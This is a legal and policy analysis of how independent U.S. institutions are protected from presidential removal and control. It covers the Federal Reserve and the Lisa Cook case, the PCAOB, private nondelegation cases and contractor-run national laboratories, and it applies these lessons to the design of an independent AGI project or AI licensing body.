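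The first step was within reach in December 2025. Three of the governors were Trump appointees, and Ma noted that removing Governor Lisa Cook could let Trump name a fourth. The bank presidents' terms were due to end in February 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just suggested that bank presidents should have lived in their districts for three years, and Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, endorsed the idea. Stephen Miran, one of Trump's appointees to the Board, had gone further before he joined the administration, proposing that the U.S. president be able to fire both governors and bank presidents at will.

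The Board acted early, announcing new terms on December 11 for 11 of the 12 bank presidents. The exception, Raphael Bostic of the Atlanta bank, had already said he would step down. A later majority could still remove a president in the middle of a term, but it would have to do so openly and give a reason, whereas it could have let a term expire quietly. Justin Wolfers, an economist at the University of Michigan, therefore overstated the protection when he wrote that the Board had "Trump-proofed the Fed". The vote was unanimous, which suggests that Trump's own appointees, including Miran, were unwilling to use the expiring terms to replace bank presidents.

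Jerome Powell made the first step harder by staying on as a governor when Kevin Warsh succeeded him as chair in 2026. Williams (2026), in *Who really controls the Fed board?*, warned of a struggle between the new chair and the rest of the Board, because the Board has few explicit rules for governing itself. From January 2027, the Senate's Democratic majority could refuse to confirm new governors, in which case dismissing a governor would remove an opponent's vote without adding an ally's.

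### Lawsuits over the bank presidents' votes

Members of Congress began to challenge the bank presidents' votes on the Federal Open Market Committee in the 1970s. They argued that anyone who helps set national monetary policy is an officer of the United States, whom the president must appoint with the Senate's consent. For years the courts avoided the question. In 1978 the federal appeals court in Washington held that Representative Henry Reuss had no standing to sue. Three years later it accepted that Senator Donald Riegle might have been injured, because he had lost the chance to vote on the bank presidents' confirmation, but it declined to hear his case because he could ask his colleagues to change the law. In 1985 it turned away businesses and individuals who blamed the committee for high interest rates, because they could not show that a committee of presidential appointees would have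 set lower ones.

One judge, Harold Greene of the trial court in Washington, did decide the question. In 1986 he ruled against Senator John Melcher and upheld the votes. He cited the long American practice of mixing public and private control over banking, and found nothing in the Constitution to stop Congress from giving private people a part in this work. The appeals court affirmed the result the next year, but on the same ground as in Riegle's case, so no higher court has approved Greene's reasoning.

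The Office of Legal Counsel defended the votes differently in 2019. It treated the bank presidents on the committee as inferior officers, validly appointed because the Board approves their appointment and can remove them. This defense is safer than Greene's in a court that takes the Appointments Clause seriously, but it makes the presidents less independent than Greene's view does, which treats them as private people whom the government does not direct. If their votes are lawful because the Board can dismiss them, their independence can be no stronger than the Board's.

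### The attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook

Cook joined the Board in 2022, and her present term runs to 2038. On August 20, 2025, William Pulte, who directs the agency that oversees federal housing finance, published a letter accusing her of mortgage fraud. According to Pulte, she had declared both a Michigan home and a Georgia home her principal residence in loan papers signed two weeks apart in 2021. Lenders often charge less for loans on a principal residence. Within half an hour Trump demanded on social media that she resign, and on August 25 he sent her a dismissal letter.

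No president had tried to fire a governor in the Federal Reserve's 111 years. Cook, who denies the charge, sued, and a trial judge ordered the Board to let her keep working. The government asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order, and on June 29, 2026, the Court refused. Chief Justice Roberts wrote the opinion, which Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Kavanaugh and Jackson joined. Roberts and Kavanaugh were the only members of the *Slaughter* majority who voted to keep Cook in office.

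The two sides disagreed about what "cause" means. The government argued that it covers any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence that is more than a disagreement over policy, and that courts could not review the president's judgment. Cook wanted to limit cause to grounds taken from other statutes, namely inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance or ineligibility for the post. That definition would exclude her private conduct before she took office.

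Roberts rejected both definitions without supplying a complete alternative. He wrote that courts may review the reason for removal, which must meet a "substantial threshold". Whether it does depends on how serious the misconduct was and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. A court should ask whether the reason shows that the governor is unfit or whether the president just wants someone more agreeable. Otherwise a president could find a past misstep to justify removing almost any governor, and governors would vote with that in mind.

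Roberts left open whether Cook's mortgages meet that standard, because he relied on a narrower ground. The Court had explained in 1901 that officials with a fixed term are entitled to notice and a hearing before removal, and he reasoned that Congress wrote the Federal Reserve Act with that rule in mind. A trial is unnecessary and an exchange of papers may be enough, but the governor must receive an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline. Trump's post, which demanded that Cook resign and linked to a news story, provided none of these.

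A Reserve Bank president might try to use the same rule, since that post also has a fixed term. That would be difficult because Roberts limited the rule to officials whom the law protects from dismissal at will, and the Federal Reserve Act lets a Reserve Bank's directors dismiss its officers "at pleasure". If the 2019 opinion is right that the Board is equally free to dismiss them, a bank president has no right to a hearing.

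Roberts also held that a court may keep a governor in office during the lawsuit. The government had argued that the remedy should be back pay instead, as it did in Perlmutter's case. If back pay were the only remedy, a president could use a weak charge to keep a governor out of office for years while the case continued. This part of the ruling may therefore matter as much to a multi-member board as the definition of cause.

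### The early banks

Roberts did not have to say more, because the government had not disputed that the protection was constitutional. But Thomas argued in dissent that it was void, and Roberts responded with a history of American central banking.

During the Revolutionary War, the Continental Congress printed so much money that its currency lost almost all its value. Congress responded by creating the Bank of North America in 1781. The government at first owned part of the bank, but private stockholders chose the directors, whose public task was to maintain a sound currency. The founders wanted creditors to believe that politicians could no longer print money whenever they needed it.

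In 1791 the First Congress chartered a successor, the First Bank of the United States, on a similar plan. Alexander Hamilton, who proposed it, thought the bank had to be "under a private not a public Direction" because he feared that the mere suspicion of political interference would ruin its credit. Congress let the charter lapse in 1811, regretted this after the War of 1812, and chartered the Second Bank in 1816. The president appointed and could remove five of that bank's 25 directors, and private stockholders chose the other 20.

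In Roberts's view, the Federal Reserve belongs to this tradition because it rests on the principle that monetary policy should be free of political interference. He conceded that it is far more powerful than the early banks but saw no reason why it had to take exactly the same form. He also pointed out that it sets its own budget, that private banks own much of it, and that their representatives help decide its policies.

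The history of the First and Second Banks supports the independence of the regional banks better than that of the Board. At the Second Bank, the president could remove the five directors he appointed but not those elected by stockholders. Neither bank had directors who, like Cook, were appointed by the president and protected from dismissal. Roberts's argument therefore works only if a court considers the early banks' purpose rather than their design.

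### Concurrences and dissents

Thomas attacked the comparison, writing that the First and Second Banks served the government as a customer and held no sovereign power. Hamilton had defended the First Bank on the ground that its rules concerned only its own property, much like those of a private partnership. The Board, by contrast, writes rules for commercial banks, can fine them up to $1 million a day for breaking its reporting requirements, limits debit card fees, and bars individuals from working in banking. After *Slaughter*, all of this is executive power. The sponsors of the 1913 act also did not think they were continuing an American tradition. Paul Warburg, whom Thomas calls the act's architect, admired the German central bank and considered the American system backward.

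Thomas distinguished the Board, which he called an executive agency, from the Reserve Banks, which the Court once described as private corporations in which the government has an interest. He objected to presidential appointees who regulate the public and whom the president cannot fire.

Justice Barrett dissented mainly because she thought the Court should not have reached the constitutional question. She also asked how history could support both the categorical rule in *Slaughter* and an exception to it announced the same day, whether all of the Board's regulatory powers are close enough to monetary policy to qualify, and whether history might justify other exceptions. Roberts gave a partial answer in a footnote, writing that the ruling covers the powers the Federal Reserve now has and does not imply that Congress could add others "attenuated from monetary policy". He did not explain why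 the Board's existing power over debit card fees belongs to monetary policy.

Justice Alito, joined by Justice Gorsuch, objected that the Court had kept the case for more than 280 days and then issued a long opinion on questions the lower courts had barely discussed. He would have let Trump remove Cook for the time being, but took no view on whether the protection is constitutional. So although the vote was five to four, only Thomas declared the protection unconstitutional.

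Kavanaugh wrote separately to stress that the government itself had accepted the Federal Reserve's independence. He feared that leaving the question open could cause economic turmoil. Jackson added that having to keep an official the president wants to fire is not the kind of injury that justifies an emergency order.

### The second attempt

Trump called the ruling "strictly procedural" and promised to act at once, the news site Semafor reported. Kitty Richards, a former Treasury official, told Semafor that the ruling had done very little to protect the Federal Reserve. Her assessment underrates the ruling, since five justices had just settled a constitutional question that could have exposed every governor to dismissal. But Roberts had expressly said that Trump could try again with proper notice, and the White House followed his instructions closely. It had demanded a response from Cook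 by early August, according to ABC News' *Trump moving forward with attempt to fire Lisa Cook* (2026).

In October Trump set up a committee to investigate Lisa Cook and announced a White House hearing for early November, as reported in PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026). The "committee of inquiry" has the same name as a panel that Roberts had mentioned in his opinion, which President Taft convened before dismissing two customs officials. Its members are Hassett, the economic adviser who had backed the residency rule for bank presidents, and two other Trump appointees, Andrea Lucas and Keith Sonderling. On November 6 both sides asked the trial judge to pause Cook's lawsuit, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026).

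The White House moved the hearing to December, but Cook declined to attend. Her lawyer called the panel a façade for a decision already made, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). The committee had warned that it might hold her absence against her.

Cook's objection may not succeed on procedure alone, because Roberts required that she have a chance to respond but did not mention a neutral judge. It could matter more to the question he postponed. If Trump dismisses her again, a court will have to decide whether the mortgages are his real reason, and a panel of his own appointees will do little to dispel the suspicion that he has another. Cook was still in office in mid-November, 15 months after Trump first told her she was fired.

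### Could a new AI body claim the same exception?

An advocate for an independent AGI project could draw heavily on Roberts. Congress in 1781 faced a new power that governments were bound to misuse in an emergency, and it restrained itself by giving that power to an outside body. A state that controls very capable AI would face similar temptations. Its opponents would suspect that it had trained the models to serve whoever is in office, and Hamilton thought such suspicion could be fatal even when it was wrong. The advocate could add that Roberts refused to limit the tradition to its eighteenth-century form.

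Roberts, however, kept the principle tied to money. His footnote shows that he would hesitate to extend the protection even to new powers of the Federal Reserve, so Congress could not safely place an AI licensing office inside the central bank. The Congressional Research Service reads *Cook* and *Slaughter* together as a hint that courts will look for founding-era precedents before they allow other exceptions, and artificial intelligence has none. If a court treated AGI as a weapon, the closest early example would be the national armories, which Congress set up in 1794 under the president's direction.

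Kavanaugh's reasons would not apply to a new AI body either. He gave weight to a century of practice and to the danger of upsetting markets that rely on it, and a new body would have no such history and no markets relying on it. The law firm Paul, Weiss observes that the limits of any further exceptions remain unclear, which leaves room for argument, but an AI exception would probably not win five votes on the present Court.

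"Private direction" is more promising if the new body copies the First Bank rather than the Board of Governors. Congress could charter a corporation, let the government own a minority share, and have private members elect every director. Such a body would not need the exception in *Cook*, because its directors would hold no federal office. Even Thomas's dissent is consistent with this, because he saw no executive power in the early banks. But the corporation could only manage its own property. It might train models and sell their use, and perhaps guard the weights. It could not license other developers, because the private nondelegation doctrine would require a federal agency to supervise it.

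Congress could instead place a public board above the private directors, as it did in 1913. That would recreate the difficulty with the Reserve Banks in a worse form, because the president could dismiss the new board's members at will under *Slaughter* and, through them, influence the directors.

Ownership is the other difficulty. Hamilton expected stockholders to protect the currency because they would lose money if the bank issued too much of it. An AI corporation's owners might gain from releasing models sooner, so their interests could work against caution. Reserve Bank stock offers a possible partial remedy, because members have little reason to press for profit when their dividends are capped and they cannot sell the stock. Congress could give votes to universities, insurers or state governments as well as AI companies, but each group would still have its own interests. The 2010 reform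 also shows that owners may not be the right people to choose a body's chief executive.

### How Jackson ended the Second Bank

The Second Bank had nearly every legal protection available. President Andrew Jackson could remove only five of its 25 directors, so he could not take it over from within. Instead, he opposed renewing its charter, which was due to expire in 1836. When Congress passed a renewal bill in 1832, Jackson vetoed it, telling voters that the bank made "the rich richer and the potent more powerful". He won reelection easily that autumn.

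Jackson did not wait for the bank's charter to run out. He had no power over most of its directors, but he could act through the government, its largest depositor. By law, only the Treasury secretary could withdraw the deposits. When Secretary William Duane refused to do so in 1833, Jackson fired him and appointed Roger Taney, who began placing the government's money in state banks.

Roberts wrote that the bank's independence "was to prove its downfall". Its private directors owed Jackson nothing and had little voter support of their own, which made them an easy target for a popular president. Congress did not try again for almost 80 years, during which the country went through five major financial panics.

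The Federal Reserve is better protected against both of Jackson's methods. Congress removed the time limit on the Reserve Banks' charters in 1927, so a president who wanted to abolish them would need a new law. The system also funds itself, so it needs no yearly appropriation. A chartered AI corporation could have a permanent charter too, but an independent income would be harder to secure. It would need vast amounts of chips and electricity, and its largest customer would probably be the federal government. A president who disliked its directors could move the government's work to a rival laboratory.

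## When does a nonprofit regulator count as part of the government?

A nonprofit regulator counts as part of the government if the government created it and keeps permanent power to choose most of the people who run it. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of American companies, meets this test even though by statute it is a nonprofit corporation and not part of the government. It has no private owners, unlike the Reserve Banks, and receives no yearly appropriation from Congress. Since July 2025, federal officials have replaced its chair and three of its other four members, and the board's budget and policies have changed with them. These changes did not require Congress to amend the statute.

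If the government does not choose a regulator's leaders, the regulator is safe from that kind of takeover. But a federal agency must then supervise its work as a regulator, and the president can dismiss the agency's head.

### A corporation to police the auditors

Until 2002 American accountants largely policed themselves, through a body that the profession funded and that could not punish anyone. After the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom collapsed, their auditors having approved misleading accounts, Congress created the PCAOB through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Congress modeled the board on the self-regulatory organizations of the securities industry, such as the New York Stock Exchange, which discipline their own members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The main difference was that accountants would not choose the board's members.

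The board was set up as a nonprofit so that it could recruit from the private sector at salaries far above the government scale, as the Supreme Court explained in a 2010 opinion on FindLaw. The chair then earned $673,000 a year. The statute, in GovInfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, provides that the board's members and staff are not federal officers or employees, and that the corporation lasts until Congress dissolves it.

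Few private corporations have powers comparable to those of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. An accounting firm must register with the board before it can audit a public company. The board writes auditing standards, inspects firms and demands documents. When the Supreme Court described the board's powers in 2010, the board could fine a firm up to $15 million and ban a person from the business for life. Willfully breaking one of the board's rules is a federal crime.

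The SEC appoints the board's five members for staggered five-year terms, and nobody may serve more than two terms. Exactly two members must be, or have been, certified public accountants. All five must serve full time, and none may share in an audit firm's profits.

Most of the board's money comes from a compulsory fee on public companies and brokers. Companies pay according to their market value. For 2026 the fee came to $306.0 million, of which companies owed $280.3 million, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (2026). The board therefore does not need the goodwill of the firms it inspects, but the SEC must approve its budget every year.

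The SEC has several other controls over the board. It must approve every board rule before the rule takes effect, and it can rewrite existing ones. It can cancel, reduce or increase a penalty, and the board needs its permission to go to court. It can also take over the board's enforcement duties by rule.

However, under the 2002 act (available on GovInfo), the SEC could not dismiss a member over a disagreement. It first had to hold a hearing and find that the member had willfully broken the law, willfully abused the position, or failed without reasonable excuse to enforce the rules.

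### Free Enterprise Fund

Beckstead and Watts, a small accounting firm in Nevada, challenged this arrangement in court after the board criticized its audits and opened a formal investigation. The Free Enterprise Fund, an advocacy group to which the firm belonged, joined the suit. The investigation ended without a penalty, and the law did not allow the firm to contest the critical report in court. The government suggested that the firm could refuse a request for documents and appeal the resulting fine. The Supreme Court would not require the firm to take that risk, and it heard the case.

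The dispute was about two layers of protection. The SEC could dismiss a board member only for the reasons in the act. Everyone in the case also assumed that the president could dismiss an SEC commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Suppose, then, that a president thought a board member was doing the job badly:

1. The president could not dismiss the member, because that power belonged to the SEC.
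2. The SEC could act only if it found one of the serious faults in the act.
3. If the SEC found none, the president could not dismiss the commissioners merely for reaching a different conclusion.

Chief Justice Roberts, writing for a five-justice majority, held that this left the president unable to oversee people who enforced federal law. Earlier cases had allowed a single layer of protection, in which the president, or someone the president could dismiss at will, judged whether there was good cause to remove an official. Here, the officials who made that judgment were themselves protected from dismissal at will.

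In its *Brief for the United States*, the Justice Department replied that the SEC's control over the board was comprehensive. The appeals court had agreed in 2008, citing the SEC's powers over rules, penalties and lawsuits. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, who now sits on the Supreme Court, dissented. Roberts sided with Kavanaugh on this point, reasoning that the board could take important enforcement steps largely on its own. He also thought changing the board's budget or powers was a poor way to supervise one member, because the SEC should not have to "destroy the Board in order to fix it".

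Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting for four justices, doubted that the second layer mattered much in practice, because commissioners who were protected from removal could shield a board member from the president even if they were free to dismiss that member. He also observed that the statute creating the SEC contains no clause protecting its commissioners from removal, so the majority had found a double layer partly by accepting the parties' assumption that the commissioners were protected.

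The accounting firm wanted the courts to stop the board from operating. Roberts instead cut only the good-cause clause from the act. Once the SEC could dismiss members at will, the president no longer faced two layers of protection from removal, and nothing in the act showed that Congress would have preferred no board. The change also helped settle whether the SEC could appoint the members. They counted as inferior officers because the SEC could direct and dismiss them, and the SEC's commissioners, who together count as the head of a department, could appoint them.

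The corporate form played no part in the board's defense. Both sides agreed that for constitutional purposes the board was part of the government.

### After Slaughter

Since the Supreme Court's 2010 decision, SEC commissioners have been able to dismiss members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board at will, and under *Slaughter* the president can now dismiss the commissioners at will too. The SEC makes binding rules and sues people who break them, much as the FTC does, and its commissioners never had written protection from removal. The president still cannot fire a board member directly, but can replace commissioners who refuse to do so. That takes longer if the president needs the Senate to confirm new ones.

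A dismissed board member might use *Slaughter* to argue for restoring the good-cause clause, but the present Court would probably reject the argument. The clause still appears in the printed code, above a note on its constitutional status. In 2010 the Court objected to two layers of protection from removal. If commissioners now serve at the president's pleasure, restoring the clause would leave only one layer, of the kind that Roberts said earlier cases had allowed. But in *Seila Law* the Court confined such protection to inferior officers with limited duties, and the PCAOB makes policy for a whole industry.

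### What changed without a new law

Republicans in Congress first tried to abolish the board. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have transferred the board's duties to the SEC. The Senate was using a procedure that lets a budget bill pass by simple majority but excludes provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. In June the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that abolishing the board did not qualify, and Republicans dropped the provision. An ordinary bill would have needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster.

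Replacing the board's members required no vote in Congress. Erica Williams, who had led the board since 2022, resigned in July 2025 at the request of SEC Chair Paul Atkins, a Trump appointee, according to the law firm Parker Poe (2026). The SEC made another member, George Botic, acting chair the day after she left (National Law Review, *SEC Announces George Botic to Serve as Acting Chair of the PCAOB*, 2025).

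On January 30, 2026, the SEC named four new board members. Demetrios Logothetis, a retired partner of the accounting firm Ernst & Young, became chair. The others were Mark Calabria from the White House budget office, Kyle Hauptman, who chaired the federal credit union regulator, and Steven Laughton, an adviser at the board. Two sitting members left before their terms ended, and a third had decided not to seek another term (Ho, *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift*, 2026). Botic was the only sitting member who stayed. Hauptman did not take his seat until August (Center for Audit Quality, *Public Policy and Technical Alert*, 2026), and that month the SEC was already inviting candidates for another vacancy (*SEC Launches Process to Appoint New PCAOB Board Members*, 2026).

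Democrats had used the same power in June 2021, when the SEC, led by President Biden's appointee, dismissed the board's chair, William Duhnke. Later that year the SEC appointed four new members, including Williams. Since 2010, the five-year term has offered board members little protection when control of the SEC passes from one party to the other.

The changes since 2025 differ in how many people had to agree to them.

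| Change | What the law requires | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abolishing the board | An act of Congress | The Senate dropped it in 2025 |
| Replacing members | A decision by the SEC, which needs no reason | Four of the five are new |
| Cutting the budget and members' pay | A vote of the board and the SEC's approval | Cuts took effect for 2026; the board has voted for a smaller budget in 2027 |
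| Loosening quality control rules | A vote of the board and the SEC's approval | The board adopted amendments in September |
| Changing inspections, enforcement priorities and offices | Decisions by the board's own leaders | Under way |

In December 2025, before the new members arrived, the old board voted unanimously to cut spending by 9.4 percent, to $362.1 million (Ho, 2025, *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*). It also cut the chair's pay by 52 percent and the other members' pay by 42 percent. The board acted under pressure from the SEC, which could have rejected its budget or dismissed its members. Roberts had called the budget a clumsy way to control a board member, but it works much better when an agency can also fire the member.

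*Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget* (Atkins, 2026) supported the smaller budget as a first step in refocusing the board on its core mission. Letting the SEC control the budget makes sense because companies must pay the fee, and neither they nor voters elect the people who set it. But the fee protects the board only from Congress and the industry, not from the SEC, which approves it. In November 2026 the new board approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent, according to *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026).

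The rules changed more slowly. In 2024 the board required the largest audit firms to hire an outside expert to judge their quality control. A June 2026 proposal would have rescinded that duty and some others, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. The board adopted amendments to the 2024 standard in September, but they also need the SEC's approval.

New leaders could decide much of the rest themselves. In June, Logothetis announced plans to revamp inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspection program*). In August, the board prepared to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). Its plan through 2030 directs enforcement toward misconduct that causes demonstrable financial harm.

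Supporters of these changes can point out that auditors had complained about Williams's plans, especially a proposed duty to look harder for fraud and other illegal acts. The new board is also still enforcing the law. In November it set up five specialized enforcement units and warned 97 firms that it might withdraw their registration, according to the PCAOB's *All Academics Updates* (2026). It is too early to tell whether investors are better or worse off. But a company that wanted gentler inspections in 2024 would have needed to persuade Williams and her colleagues, and by 2026 the SEC had replaced nearly all of them.

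### When a corporation is the government

The agreement in *Free Enterprise Fund* that the board was part of the government rested on *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995). Michael Lebron, an artist, had rented a huge billboard in New York's Pennsylvania Station for a work attacking the Coors family's support for conservative causes. Amtrak, which controlled the space, rejected the display because it was political. Lebron argued that this violated his right to free speech, which he could assert only against the government.

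Eight of the nine justices agreed that Amtrak was the government for this purpose. Justice Scalia reasoned that officials could otherwise escape the Constitution by setting up a corporation to do their work. He accepted that Congress's description of Amtrak as a private company settled some statutory questions, such as whether Amtrak had to follow the procedures of ordinary agencies, but said it could not settle whether Amtrak had to respect free speech.

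Scalia also explained why an earlier case about Conrail, a freight railway, had reached a different result. The government chose most of Conrail's directors too, but only until the company had repaid enough of its federal debt. The government's control of Amtrak was permanent. An AI company in which the government briefly took a controlling stake, perhaps during a financial rescue, might therefore remain private, while one that Congress founded and the president staffed would not.

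*Lebron* concerned an individual's rights, but twenty years later, in *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015), the Court applied similar reasoning to the separation of powers. Congress had told Amtrak and a federal agency to jointly write performance standards for passenger trains. The standards affected freight companies because Amtrak runs on their tracks, and a freight company that delayed Amtrak's trains could be ordered to pay damages. The freight companies objected that a private business was helping to regulate them.

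The Court unanimously held that Amtrak was governmental here as well. The government owned nearly all of its stock, chose most of its directors, set many of its goals and gave it more than $1 billion a year. The holding resolved the objection about private regulation, but it also made Amtrak subject to the constitutional rules on how officials are appointed and removed.

The freight companies then won on another ground. In 2016 the D.C. Circuit ruled that Congress had violated due process by letting Amtrak, which had its own commercial interests, help regulate companies that competed with it for use of the tracks. Two years later the court solved the problem by striking out a clause that let an arbitrator settle disagreements, so Amtrak could no longer impose a standard that the federal agency opposed. An AGI project with power to license its commercial rivals would face the same objection,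 even if everyone accepted that it was part of the government.

### When a private body may regulate

The private nondelegation doctrine comes from cases about the coal industry. A 1935 law let the larger producers and a majority of miners fix wages and hours for everyone else. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936) the Supreme Court struck this down, objecting that it gave some businesses power over their competitors. Congress then had boards of coal producers propose prices to a federal commission, which decided whether to adopt them. The Court upheld that version in 1940.

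The Supreme Court applied the same distinction in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A nonprofit company helps calculate the charge that telephone companies pay to subsidize service for poor and rural customers. Six justices found this lawful because the Federal Communications Commission sets the charge and the nonprofit only supplies forecasts and advice. Lower courts accept this principle but have disagreed about how closely an agency must supervise a private body that investigates and punishes people.

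The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private corporation through which American brokers regulate themselves. The government does not appoint its governors, but nearly every firm that sells securities to the public has to belong to it. *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024) arose from a fast-track proceeding to expel Alpine, a broker in Utah. The SEC could review an expulsion only after it took effect, by which time the broker might have gone out of business. The D.C. Circuit held that this was probably unlawful and barred FINRA from expelling Alpine before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court let the proceeding itself continue, although Judge Justin Walker would have stopped it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025.

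The PCAOB's statute avoids this difficulty by immediately suspending a penalty when a firm asks the SEC to review it. In this respect the SEC supervises the PCAOB more closely than it supervises FINRA, and it also appoints the PCAOB's members.

In 2020 Congress assigned a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules on doping and track safety. The Authority's rules needed approval from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which could not at first rewrite them. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in 2022 that this gave the FTC too little control. Within weeks, Congress amended the law to let the FTC change the rules or write its own.

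That satisfied the Fifth Circuit about rulemaking, but in 2024 it struck down the authority's enforcement powers. The authority decided whom to investigate, search and charge, while the FTC could review the outcome only at the end. Two other appeals courts disagreed. The Sixth Circuit reasoned that the FTC could use its new power over the rules to give itself an earlier role. The Fifth Circuit's view resembles Roberts's 2010 doubt that the SEC could supervise the accounting board's daily work by issuing general rules. In June 2025 the Supreme Court sent all three cases back for reconsideration in light of *Consumers' Research*, without deciding which view was correct.

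### A nonprofit that licenses AI developers

Suppose Congress creates a nonprofit, the AI Licensing Corporation, and bars companies from releasing a very capable model without the corporation's license. The corporation tests a model, finds that it helps users build biological weapons, and refuses to license it. The president is close to the developer and wants the model released.

In one version of the law, which follows the PCAOB's design, the commerce secretary appoints the corporation's five directors for fixed terms. Under *Lebron* the corporation is part of the government, and its directors are officers because they decide who may sell a product. The president tells the secretary to replace three of them. If the secretary refuses, the president replaces the secretary with someone who will agree. The new majority then grants the license, and the corporation's nonprofit status and fee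 income do not prevent this.

In another version, universities, insurers and professional societies elect the directors, and no official can dismiss them. The corporation is now private, so an agency must supervise it. If Congress gives this task to the Commerce Department, the department must approve the licensing rules, and after *Alpine* a cautious drafter would also let it review a refusal before the refusal puts a company out of business. The president can still tell the secretary to overturn the directors' decision, so the model is released in this version too.

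Mixing government-appointed and privately elected directors does not help. If the government names four of nine directors, the corporation probably stays private and still needs a supervising agency, but if the government has permanent authority to name five, the corporation becomes governmental. Private elections with no supervising agency would give the directors the independence that a designer wants, but the private nondelegation doctrine forbids that arrangement.

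The private version still has an advantage because the directors who found the danger keep their jobs after the secretary overrules them, and they can publish the test results if the law allows it. The secretary would have to issue a decision contradicting those results, and a court might reject that decision as arbitrary if someone with standing sued. In the governmental version, the new directors could order another test or rewrite the finding, and outsiders might never learn that the first result was different.

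Congress could build on this by having the private corporation do the testing and a federal department do the licensing. The department would have to publish the corporation's report before ruling on a license, and explain in writing any decision to disregard the report. A president could still force the release of a dangerous model, but could not as easily change the test results to justify the release.

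## How independent are national laboratories run by contractors?

Most scientists at American national laboratories work for a university, nonprofit or company that runs the laboratory under contract, while the government owns the land, buildings and equipment. The president cannot dismiss the laboratory's director, who holds no federal post. But the Energy Department approves the choice of director, authorizes each year's work and can give the contract to someone else. Private employment has protected scientists' jobs better than it has protected their access to classified information, their budgets or their influence over how the government uses their research.

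The contractor form matters for an AGI project because research is one of the tasks that may not be executive. It also matters because plans for a government AI effort often refer to the Manhattan Project, which was the first to use contractors on this scale.

### From Los Alamos to 17 laboratories

In early 1943 General Leslie Groves, who ran the army's atomic bomb project, planned to commission the scientists at a new laboratory in Los Alamos, New Mexico, as army officers. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, was willing to wear a uniform. The physicists Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher objected that military rank would stifle scientific argument and keep good people away. Groves agreed to civilian staff for the first phase of the work, and he never carried out his plan to militarize the laboratory after that phase.

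The University of California employed and paid the staff and bought supplies, although its officials did not at first know what the laboratory was for. Groves, not the university, chose Oppenheimer, and in July 1943 he ordered his security officers to clear Oppenheimer despite their doubts.

The Atomic Energy Commission took over the wartime sites in 1947 and kept the contract system, which let it recruit people who did not want to join the civil service. In 1949 President Truman asked the telephone company AT&T to run the Sandia laboratory, which it did without a fee until 1993. The Energy Department inherited these sites and now has 17 national laboratories. Contractors run 16 of them, and federal employees run the other, the National Energy Technology Laboratory. Among the contractors, Stanford University operates SLAC, a Honeywell subsidiary operates Sandia, and the nonprofit Battelle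 helps run several laboratories.

In *United States v. New Mexico* (1982), the federal government argued that the companies managing its atomic sites in the state shared its immunity from state taxes. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the companies remained separate businesses with their own aims, however closely the government directed their work. The ruling supports the view that laboratory managers are not federal officers, but it does not establish that they are independent of the government.

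### The terms of a laboratory contract

Lawyers call these agreements management and operating contracts. Their details vary by laboratory, but most terms come from federal procurement rules.

| Term | How it works | Whom it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | The contractor hires, pays and promotes the staff | Scientists |
| Director | The contractor chooses; a department official must approve in writing | Both |
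| Removal | The department can have someone taken off the work, with the energy secretary's approval | Department |
| Yearly work | The department authorizes tasks and their cost | Department |
| Research the laboratory chooses | The director can usually spend up to about 6 percent of the budget on it, under a plan the department approves | Scientists |
| Objectivity | Federal rules require the laboratory to work objectively and avoid conflicts of interest | Scientists |
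| Fee | The department grades the contractor and sets much of the fee accordingly | Department |
| Departmental orders | The department can add new ones after giving the contractor notice and time to comment | Department |
| Security | The department decides who may see secrets and can cut the fee after a breach | Department |
| Extension and competition | The department can extend the contract or invite rival bids when it expires | Department |
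| Termination | The government can end the contract early for its own convenience, if it pays the costs | Department |

The removal clause gives the department something close to a power of dismissal. It lets the department take people off the laboratory's work if it considers them incompetent, careless, insubordinate or harmful to its mission and the contractor has not acted first. It also covers the contractor's most senior manager when performance has been seriously deficient. Removal does not itself end a person's employment with the contractor. A university might offer them a post on campus, but a company that exists only to run one laboratory has no other work to offer.

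The department exercises its most regular control through the yearly work plan. It sends guidance, and the laboratory proposes tasks and costs. If the two sides can't agree, the contracting officer can set the tasks alone, and the laboratory may not spend money on anything the department has not approved. A director who disagreed with the department about whom an AGI model should obey could object, but could not build a different model at the government's expense.

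The government also keeps broad rights in data that a laboratory produces under the contract. If the contractor left, the weights of a model trained there would almost certainly stay at the laboratory, along with the computers.

The rule on objectivity has no comparable means of enforcement. A contractor that softened its findings to please the department would break the rule, but the department itself would have to complain. The department's scientific integrity policy, which includes rules on scientists' freedom to discuss their findings, is also weak because the department can rewrite it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to undo the Biden administration's changes to such policies.

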